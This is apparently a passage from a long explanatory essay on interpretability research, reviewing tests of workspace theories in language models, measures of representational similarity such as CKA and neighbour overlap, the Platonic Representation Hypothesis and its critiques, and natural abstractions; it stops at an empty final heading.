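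Broadcasting is harder to judge. The blocks of neurons that follow a layer amplify token directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the researchers chose token directions for their average effect on the output, so we would expect them to be influential. The evidence from attention heads is more specific. Some heads copy token directions much more faithfully than other directions. When the researchers disabled the top 1%, the rate at which the model could report an idea planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

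To test for ignition, the researchers blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, J-space activity followed the blend smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled near the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for a test of this kind, welcome the result but say ignition still needs a full demonstration. One difficulty is that the network's activity as a whole made the same sharp switch, with the J-space only slightly ahead. A network that settles on one answer in its middle layers would produce much the same result, whether or not representations compete to enter a special channel.

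Other parts of the theory have no counterpart in a language model. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache predicted dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. They regard this as an implementation detail that matters little to the theory's main claim.

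The lack of evidence for modules matters more. A workspace is supposed to connect specialised modules that otherwise work independently, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of such modules outside the J-space. Han and colleagues found neurons that matter mainly to one domain, but they studied other models and did not test whether those neurons work independently of the rest. Neither study shows both specialised parts and a shared channel in the same network.

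## Measuring whether two models represent things alike

Han et al. and Gurnee et al. studied different models, so combining their findings requires assuming that the models work alike. Interpretability researchers often assume this because they hope that what they learn from a small open model will hold for a larger one. One way to check is to compare the models' representations. Comparing them neuron by neuron rarely works, since the models may have different numbers of neurons, and neuron 12 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Researchers therefore usually compare relations between items. For example, if one model has similar activations for cats and dogs but very different ones for buses, they check whether the other does too.

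### Pictures and captions

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect models to converge more as they grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, partly because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Pictures and texts are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, so a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text might end up with similar representations.

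To test this, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave each picture to an image model and its caption to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in the image model, and the ten other captions whose activations in the language model were most similar to those of its own caption. They then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. They did this for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and kept the highest score.

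Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with the image models. The scores were highest for CLIP, which is unsurprising because it learned from pictures paired with text. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

The highest score for a language model and an image model trained without captions was about 0.16, so the two shared on average 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. They also acknowledge that a picture and its caption contain different information, which may limit how similar the representations can become, and longer captions did raise the scores.

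### Two measures that can disagree

The measure in this experiment is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For n items and lists of k neighbours, it is

overlap = average over all n items of (number of neighbours in both lists ÷ k)

The main alternative is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the models' whole similarity tables. To make a model's table, a researcher first shifts the activations so that each position in the list averages zero across the items. The similarity of two items is then the sum of the products of their activations, position by position. If K is the table for one model and L is the table for the other,

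CKA = sum of K × L over all entries ÷ √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

CKA is 1 if the tables are the same apart from an overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated in this sense.

Three invented models show how the two measures can disagree. Each represents five items with a single number.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Dog | −4 | 0 | −6 |
| Apple | −1 | 8 | −3 |
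| Car | 4 | −3 | 5 |
| Bus | 6 | −4 | 8 |

Models A and B agree on every item's nearest neighbour, so their overlap with k = 1 is 1. In both, the cat and the dog are closest to each other, as are the car and the bus, and the apple is closest to the dog. But model B puts the vehicles near the animals and the apple far from everything, so the similarity tables differ. For example, the similarity of cat and dog is (−5) × (−4) = 20 in model A and (−1) × 0 = 0 in model B. The products of matching entries add up to 1,521, and the denominator is 94 × 90 = 8,460, so CKA is 0.18.

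Model C has nearly the same overall layout as model A, and their CKA is 0.94. But in model C the cat and the apple are each other's nearest neighbours, so the overlap with model A is only three out of five, or 0.6. Model B is more similar to model A than model C is when measured by neighbour overlap, but much less similar when measured by CKA.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same kind. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable, but they argued it after seeing the weaker result, which is a reason to check the trend in other ways.

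### Similarity by chance

Two models with nothing in common would still share some neighbours by chance. If their lists are unrelated, each of the k items in one list has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being in the other, so the expected fractional overlap is also k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, this is 10/1,023, or slightly below 0.01. For the five invented items, it is much higher, at 1/4. This chance level doesn't depend on the models' widths, meaning how many numbers each model uses to represent an item.

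For CKA they make a large difference. Suppose both models represent n items with d independent random numbers each. If X and Y are the tables of activations after centring, with one row for each item, an equivalent formula for CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY is the sum of products of a column in X with a column in Y, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries in a table. XᵀY has d² entries with an average square of n − 1, so the top of the fraction averages (n − 1)d². In XᵀX, the d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal also have an average square of n − 1. The d entries on the diagonal pair a column with itself, so their average square is much larger, at (n − 1)(n + 1). The squares of all the entries in XᵀX therefore sum to (n − 1)d(n + d) on average, and the same is true of YᵀY. Dividing one average by the other gives a chance level of about d/(n + d).

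| Width of both models | Chance CKA with 1,000 items | Chance CKA with 10,000 items | Chance overlap of ten neighbours with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Two models' similarity tables can look alike even when they contain no shared information about the items. Long random lists of numbers are nearly perpendicular to each other, so if each model represents the items with such lists, every item is very similar to itself and barely similar to any other. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else.

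This can produce a false trend. If the models have different widths, the chance level is the geometric mean of their values of d/(n + d). With 1,024 items and an image model 768 wide, it is 0.53 for a language model 2,048 wide and 0.62 for one 8,192 wide. More capable language models are usually wider, so CKA could rise with capability even if their representations became no more like the image model's. These figures only illustrate the problem, because real activations aren't independent random numbers, and correlations between them make the effective width smaller.

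Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder and show that it also affects models that have something in common. In one of their constructions, two representations share a signal, and their CKA should be 0.25 if the signal makes up half of each. But the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of items fixed.

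Depth causes another problem, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs, while a 24-layer model and an 80-layer model have 1,920. Even if every score is due to chance, the best of many will tend to be higher than the best of a few. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller but still favours deeper models.

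### Correcting scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level for each pair of models instead of relying on a formula. They keep the order of the pictures but shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about a frog. This changes which caption goes with which picture but leaves each model's activations the same. They then recalculate the similarity score, and repeat the process several hundred times.

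With 200 shuffles, they sort the real score and the 200 shuffled scores together and take the 11th highest as the threshold. If the threshold is c and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = (real score − c) ÷ (1 − c)

with negative results set to zero. A real score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 give 0.2. If there is no relationship between the models, the corrected score will be above zero at most 5% of the time.

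When the reported score is the best among many pairs of layers, that search has to be repeated for each shuffle. The researchers apply the same shuffled order to every layer, recalculate all the scores and keep the highest. They confirmed with random data that correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best would leave some of the inflation in place.

They applied this correction to the pictures and captions from the original experiment, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 image models, for 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how closely the scores followed the language models' ability.

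| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity (how well one set of activations fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The high uncorrected correlation for CKA is compatible with the very weak trend in the original study, because a correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not how much they rise.

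Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging only on which items are near which others, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. When they tested a version of CKA that focuses on items close together, it showed no agreement after correction, so models seem to match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are. Comparing video models with language models gave similar results, although only the larger video models showed the trend in shared neighbours.

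A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the paper's statement that the CKA trend "largely disappears" is more accurate than saying there is no trend. The paper's results also concern growth in similarity, which is what convergence means. A large model and a small one could both be quite similar to an image model without the larger one being more similar.

### Ten neighbours out of fifteen million

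Neighbour overlap remained after the correction for chance, but the measure has another weakness. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, but they may not be very near. If a collection has only one picture of a violin, its neighbours in both models might be a guitar, a piano and an orchestra because the collection contains nothing closer.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 original items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. They used DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and the language model OpenLLaMA.

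| Collection | Overlap for ten neighbours | Overlap for the single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items from the web | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Both models found closer neighbours in the larger collection, but the two models' neighbours were different. For a picture of a car, the image model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

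The overlap of 0.008 is still far above the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours out of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance does not show convergence to a single representation. They also compared two language models or two image models in the same enlarged collections, and the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. This supports their reply because it shows that the measure can detect detailed agreement in a large collection.

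Overlap between the image and language models also stayed stable when the researchers let the list of neighbours grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, which is 150,000 neighbours for 15 million items. This changes how one should read the Aristotelian hypothesis, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about the nearest 1%. The agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction therefore concerns broad categories more than close resemblances.

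The trend with ability also depended on how many neighbours were counted. With a million Wikipedia items, better language models no longer shared noticeably more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but they did share more of the nearest 1%. Newer models also fell short of the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. Among models that beat the best one in the 2024 study on at least one benchmark, ability on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer predicted similarity to DINOv2. The old trend line predicted their similarity scores less accurately than guessing the average score for every model. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. Every comparison used DINOv2, so similarity might have kept rising with a better image model, although four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result.

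Short captions might also explain the disagreement, because they leave out much of the picture. To test this, the researchers had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Longer captions raised agreement, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The researchers also measured how well image models agreed with one another on the same pictures. Agreement between image and language models was 83–92% as high when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured with representational similarity analysis, which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings.

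They explain the gap by noting that CKA depends mostly on a few broad differences between items, on which the models agree, whereas the ranking counts every pair. When they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75, which fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. But within single categories, the rankings reached 77–85% of the level for image models, which is better than for the collection as a whole, so the agreement isn't entirely confined to broad differences.

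### Joining all the items

Gröger and colleagues found that neighbour overlap survived the correction but CKA mostly did not. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact similarities. Either difference could explain the result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two differences by adding a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances.

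Their measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. To build one, a researcher considers the pairs from closest to furthest apart and links each pair unless a chain of links already connects them. A tree for n items always has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the five-item example, both models' trees link the cat to the dog, the dog to the apple and the car to the bus. The last link, which joins the vehicles to the other items, runs from the car to the apple in model A and from the car to the cat in model B, so the score is 3/4.

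Using the same 204 pairs of models and the same correction, You and colleagues found that the two models' trees in every pair shared more links than chance would explain. The scores generally rose with model size and closely followed neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

The researchers then required the models to agree on distances too. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

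weight = exp(−|log of distance in model 1 − log of distance in model 2| ÷ τ)

The distances are first put on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

| τ | Share of the neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
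| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

These falls are partly built in, since a stricter comparison can only lower the scores, and the last row discards links whose lengths differ by more than a few per cent. You and colleagues put more weight on how the advantage of larger models shrank, for both neighbours and trees, as the comparison became stricter. They conclude that the distinction between which items are related and how far apart they are matters much more than scale.

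### Why the four studies disagree

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies reached different conclusions about largely the same models because they required different kinds of agreement. One requirement is stronger than another if any two models that meet the first must also meet the second. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on the order of those distances, and models that agree on the order must have the same nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, if one model's distances are the squares of another's, the order and the neighbours are the same, but the distances are not.

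Some requirements cannot be ranked against each other. Models A and B agree on every nearest neighbour but not on the whole tree, and other models can have the same tree but different lists of neighbours. The requirements therefore form a branching order called a lattice. Read strictly, Huh and colleagues' hypothesis belongs at the top, because their mathematical account has ideal models agreeing on all the distances. Their evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

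This explains how the results can be compatible, but Shi, Han and colleagues also dispute what three of the studies infer from them. Their simplest objection concerns the minimum spanning trees, which always contain the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Two models that give items the same nearest neighbours will therefore share many links. In the five-item example, all three shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, and the models differ on the only link that joins the larger groups. In the real models, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but did not clearly increase with model size. The spanning trees are therefore weak evidence that models are converging in how they arrange the whole collection.

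They also point out that the ten nearest items move closer as the collection grows, so the drop in overlap from 0.135 to 0.008 comes at least partly from comparing much smaller distances. Koepke and colleagues make the same point, and their comparison between models of the same kind shows that the drop is not inevitable. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Koepke and colleagues stress that image and language models disagree about small distances, while the other paper stresses that this doesn't show whether they agree about larger ones.

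The objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis is more serious, because it concerns the correction that removed the CKA trend. The best real score and the best shuffled score can come from different pairs of layers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one pair has a real CKA of 0.6 and a chance level of 0.3, while a second pair has 0.55 and 0.5. Correcting the first pair on its own gives (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Correcting the best score across both pairs gives (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, because the threshold comes from the second pair. If larger models are more likely to have a layer with a high chance level, the correction lowers their scores more.

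Shi, Han and colleagues found that this can reverse a trend. In the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, the trend in CKA with model size was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. They could predict the drop from the activations of each model separately. When they chose the layers in advance, halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. So the correction is a sound test of whether two models have anything in common, but a poor way to tell whether larger models have more in common. Whether models are converging in their overall arrangement of items remains an open question.

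Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing which layers to compare before looking at the scores. Using many more items than the models have dimensions would also lower the chance level of CKA. Overlap is worth reporting for several list lengths, since a single length shows agreement at only one level of detail.

### When shared neurons hide agreement

All these measures compare relations between items, so their results don't depend on which neuron does what. Other researchers match individual neurons to find out whether two networks represent the same contents in the same way. Superposition can make the networks look more different than they are.

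Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compare a network in which each neuron responds to a single content with one in which a neuron responds equally to three unrelated contents. Even if both networks represent all three contents perfectly, the mixed neuron's correlation with a neuron for any one of them is only 1/√3, or 0.58. Two networks can also both have mixed neurons but combine contents differently. If one has a neuron for cats and cars and the other has a neuron for cars and boats, the correlation between those two neurons is 0.5.

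To see whether training produces such differences, the researchers trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network had to store up to 64 known contents in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The researchers scored how similarly neurons in the two networks combined the contents that both stored, and almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the autoencoders' features instead of the neurons. Similarity increased sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and came close to 1 for the largest. It decreased for those with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks had stored different contents. Because the autoencoders had more features than the networks had neurons, the researchers used autoencoders with random weights as a control.

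They found similar but less conclusive increases in the deeper layers of image classifiers, where nobody knows the true features. An imperfect match is also hard to interpret there, because it may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations share only some of their features.

Superposition can affect similarity tables too, because the interference between overlapping features may differ from model to model. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that the features of sparse autoencoders often agreed more closely across image and language models than the original activations did. Subtracting each model's average activation and putting all the items on the same scale also consistently increased agreement. Some of the measured difference between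 models therefore comes from how they store information, and researchers can remove part of it.

They also suggest why models might share neighbours but not distances. Suppose that every item has a short list of attributes, such as "animal" or "red", and that all good models represent roughly the same attributes. Items with many attributes in common will be close together in every model. But one model may give more weight to colour and another to shape, so the distances will differ.

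On this account, wider models might genuinely resemble one another more. Bangachev and colleagues found that autoencoder features overlapped less in wider models, which would reduce interference. The original activations did not become closer to perpendicular, though they would have if real models behaved like the random numbers used to calculate chance CKA. This casts doubt on that calculation as an explanation for real models, but not on the shuffling method, which measures the chance level from the models' own activations.

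### Which differences should count

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as the idea that models converge to the same representation "up to some transform". The claim means little until someone specifies the transform, because every measure of similarity ignores some differences between models.

| Measure | Changes to a model that leave the score the same |
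|---|---|
| One-to-one matching of neurons | Reordering the neurons |
| CKA | Shifting or rotating all the activations, or enlarging them equally in every direction |
| Canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching weighted sums | Any reversible linear map |
| Representational similarity analysis | Any change that keeps all pairs of items in the same order of distance |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each item's list of nearest neighbours |

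Allowing more changes to the activations makes it easier to match two models, but the match is weaker evidence that they represent things alike. If the models have at least as many dimensions as there are items, a linear map can usually turn one model's activations for those items into the other's exactly, whatever the models have learned, so finding such a map isn't evidence that they are alike. Saha and colleagues restricted their linear maps for a similar reason.

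Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should state which changes they ignore as part of their claim. For example, two perpendicular directions stay perpendicular under rotation, but uneven stretching can change this, while a content that occupies a two-dimensional subspace still does so after either change. A researcher who finds a subspace with a method that allows any linear map, and then reports the angle between two of its directions, makes a stronger claim without justifying it.

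The choice is also not entirely up to the researcher, because some changes to a network's activations have no effect on what it does. An attention head determines which tokens to draw on by multiplying two lists of numbers, called a query and a key, position by position and adding up the results. In the simplest kind of head, if someone doubles the first number in every query and halves the first number in every key, the sums stay the same, and so does everything the network does. But the angles and distances between the queries change, so CKA could show a difference between two copies of a network that always give the same output.

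## Deciding what agreement between models shows

Even when two models agree by a measure chosen in advance and corrected for chance, the agreement can have several causes. Similarly, two newspapers may print the same story because each sent a reporter or because both copied a news agency. The second newspaper adds much to our confidence in the story only if it sent its own reporter. Researchers have used agreement between networks to support three claims, each stronger than the last.

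### Universality

The most modest claim is universality. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), similar features form in different networks, and similar weights connect them into circuits. This assumes that features are real units that researchers can find again, and that the feature they find in a second network is the same one, not a different one that is active on the same inputs. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would be active on many of the same pictures.

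Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several image classifiers of different designs, and saw a couple of such simple features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. Better evidence would include the connections between neurons. In InceptionV1, a curve detector receives positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors at each point along its curve, and negative weights from those that respond to the opposite curve. A researcher could look for the same arrangement of weights in another network.

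Another test is to join two networks. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who fed the output of one image classifier's early layers into the later layers of another through a simple, trained connecting layer. The combined network still performed well, even when one network had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the second network had to use what the first one represented, although the connecting layer may account for some of the performance.

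### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the world as well as networks. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out a plan to test it. An abstraction here is a summary of a thing that omits most of its details and keeps the information that matters elsewhere. For example, when balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision, until nobody can predict where a given ball will be. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, and someone across the room needs only those three numbers to predict the box's effects.

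The hypothesis has three parts: that the information about a thing that is relevant far away fits into a short summary, that these summaries are the concepts people use, such as trees and cars, and that many kinds of mind and machine learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth argues that something like the first part must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. For example, the speed of a sled could depend on billions of things, but controlling about a dozen is enough to make it repeatable. In a simulation of a randomly connected system, two distant regions of 110 variables shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. That supports the first part but not the second, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random system.

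The theorems behind the hypothesis leave large gaps. The main theorem covers only information that survives over an unlimited distance. This excludes most of the abstractions that people find useful, such as the speed of a gear, which matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy. The theorems also don't cover how a system stores a summary. Two systems could hold the same information in forms that nobody could translate into each other, which would be little help to someone trying to interpret them.

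The definitions also depend on how one describes a system. Wentworth later proposed that natural abstractions depend only on redundant information, which one can recover from many parts of a system. Suppose two particles always stay close together, and are now at positions 4.9 and 5.1. Either position is a good guide to the other, so their rough location is redundant. But one can also describe the pair by its midpoint, 5.0, and the distance between the particles, 0.2. Neither number helps to predict the other, so this description has no redundancy. A defender can reply that some descriptions fit the physics better, because things mostly affect their neighbours. This reply helps, but it doesn't clearly rule out the second description, since physicists use midpoints too.

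### From agreement to reality

The Platonic argument goes further, using the growing similarity of models to support a claim about what they are approaching. It relies on two familiar premises, that all data come from one underlying reality and that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The third premise is that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, and so are more likely to learn the same one. Small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different substitutes.

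If these premises are true, models should approach a common solution to their tasks. That solution need not be a model of reality, because the tasks might reward something else. For example, a model that predicts text perfectly has learned what people write, including their mistakes. Huh and colleagues nevertheless relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories approach the truth.

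### Four rival causes

Networks may agree because of how the world is or because of other things they share. A researcher can separate these causes by changing one and checking whether the networks still agree.

| What the models share | Why they would agree | A control that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| A world | The same things lie behind both models' data | Keep the notation or type of sensor, but change the facts, for example in a simulated world |
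| Data | Both models pick up the habits of the people who wrote the texts or took the pictures | Keep the facts, but change who or what records them, or in what notation |
| An architecture | Both networks process any input in similar ways | Compare untrained networks, then train different designs on the same data |
| An objective | Training rewards both networks for the same predictions | Keep the data and the design, but reward something else |

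If models stop agreeing after one of these changes, their agreement depended on what was changed, though it may also have depended on other things. The influence of the world and the influence of the data are the hardest to separate. Comparing an image model with a language model doesn't fully separate them, even though one learned from pictures and the other from text, because people took the pictures, wrote the captions and chose what to photograph and describe. The cameras also record the range of light that human eyes can see.

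### What untrained networks agree about

Usama and Chang (2026) ran the first half of the architecture control in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, lower than the 0.864 for models with random weights.

Chance alone can produce high CKA scores. Two models that represented each of the 800 problems with 3,000 independent random numbers would have an expected CKA of 0.79. But the untrained models also shared more of their five nearest neighbours (59%, compared with 44% for trained models), and chance would produce an overlap below 1%. So untrained networks do tend to represent the same problems as similar. This overlap can only come from the prompts themselves, such as their length and the words they have in common.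 All 14 models are transformers, the design behind most current language models, and a transformer mixes information from the whole prompt even when its weights are random.

The Platonic hypothesis is that trained models become more alike as they improve. Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart, and they call this the opposite of what the hypothesis implies. But the two claims are compatible, because two networks could lose a superficial resemblance early in training and gain a deeper one later. The result does show that a high raw similarity score is no evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

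The researchers also sorted the problems by how many of the models had solved them. CKA was 0.897 for problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 for those that at least ten solved. If models agreed because they had each found the truth, one would expect more agreement on the easier problems. But the pattern depended on the subject. Agreement on hard problems was higher by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, higher by a negligible 0.007 for common sense, and lower by 0.122 in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs a separate test.

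They explain the main pattern by how the models distribute their attention. On hard problems, attention spreads more evenly over the prompt, so each model's activity comes closer to an average of the whole prompt. This would also help explain why untrained networks agree, since they haven't learned to attend to anything in particular. The evidence is a moderate correlation in six models, which does not establish the cause.

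Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The trained models score 0.612 on the full set of problems but at least 0.83 on the hard and easy ones separately. Smaller samples may explain part of this, because the chance level in the example above rises to 0.94 with about 200 problems. The paper also reports that agreement falls from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer at which a probe can first predict whether a model will answer correctly, yet it gives a score of 0.917 for deep layers. The finding that untrained models agree more is safer than any of the exact values, because two different measures support it.

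### Why models agree about numbers

Different models represent numbers in unusually similar ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* and earlier work found similar circles in several models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that different models' embeddings (the lists of numbers with which they first represent each token) are consistently more similar for numbers than for random pieces of words. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of this agreement by changing one thing at a time.

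In the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out in every model examined, including transformers, language models with other designs and older methods that represent words by the words that appear near them. The same patterns stood out in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, without any model. People presumably write 50 and 100 more often than 49 and 103, so the frequency of a number rises and falls with its last digit.

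A repeating pattern in how a model represents numbers may not be enough to classify them. Suppose a model represents each number by a single value, and the values for 0, 2 and 4 are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, while those for 1, 3 and 5 are 1, 1.1 and 1.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even. If the values are instead 0, 1 and 2 for the even numbers and 1, 2 and 3 for the odd ones, no threshold separates them, even though the odd numbers are still 1 higher on average and the pattern that repeats every two numbers is exactly as strong. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen with a pattern that repeats at any interval, however strong it is.

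So they also trained probes to recover a number's last digit from its embedding. Their models received a number such as 347 as a single token, so nothing in the input showed that it ended in 7. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, scored about 0. It had learned from the same 10 billion tokens, and its embeddings repeated more strongly every 10 numbers than the transformer's did. The LSTM did learn the digits when it was given residual connections, which give a network its residual stream. Architecture therefore affects whether models agree about last digits, but not whether their embeddings repeat.

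To test the role of the data, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text.

| Change to the text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
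| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

The repetition at 2, 5 and 10 survived all of these changes, even the last. A count of tokens is enough to produce this repetition, so a researcher who compared only the repeating patterns would have found nearly universal agreement and might have mistaken it for a shared understanding of number. The scores for the last digit fell gradually, which suggests that models learn digits from several sources, including the surrounding words and nearby numbers.

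Fu and colleagues also changed the objective, by training models only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and took up several tokens, the models learned to separate them by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, as models trained on text did. When the sums fitted into one token, the models did not learn this, and what they learned varied with the random seed. Both cases used the same arithmetic but split the text into tokens differently. In the longer sums, each token holds three digits, so the model has to add within each group and carry, which forces it to work with remainders.

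The most revealing control kept the sums the same but changed the notation. When the researchers wrote the sums in base 15, the models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, they learned no consistent set. Addition follows the same rules in every base, so the agreement on 2, 5 and 10 reflects how people write numbers rather than a distinction in the numbers themselves. In models trained on ordinary text, results for remainders after division by 3 stayed close to chance. If people wrote numbers in base 15, such models might agree just as well on remainders after division by 3. This is an extrapolation, because the base-15 models were trained only on sums and there is no large body of ordinary text in that base.

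### Scale and observer

Some objections would remain even if controls had ruled out shared data. One is that useful categories depend on the size and senses of whoever uses them. Models trained on photographs represent dogs and chairs rather than quarks or clusters of galaxies because of what people photograph. Categories in physics also depend on choices. To define the entropy of a gas by counting its possible arrangements, physicists first divide a continuous range of positions and speeds into cells, and the motion of the molecules doesn't determine how large the cells should be. A system trained on simulated molecules might settle on categories with no human counterpart. If so, agreement among current models would show only which categories suit objects of about our size, as our instruments record them.

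The best reply accepts that categories depend on the scale people choose, but denies that this makes them arbitrary, because the world determines which summaries predict well at that scale. For example, the day someone bought a ring won't predict its melting point, whatever people's interests are. Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts of natural kinds require only that a category support successful predictions, not that it suit every observer.

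Wentworth similarly concedes that people on a tropical island may never form a concept of snow. He claims only that those who do form one will arrive at the same concept, rather than one of the countless others that differ from it slightly. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are alike except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. The second might never form the concept "blue", but hardly anyone would conclude from this that blue is not a natural abstraction.

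This defence makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If its defenders can attribute every missing concept to a difference in senses, scale or experience, no disagreement counts against it. To make it testable, they would have to state in advance which systems should agree. For example, two systems with the same sensors and the same freedom to explore, but different goals, should form concepts that can be translated into each other. If their concepts predicted equally well but no translation worked, that would count against the hypothesis.

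### The disjunction problem

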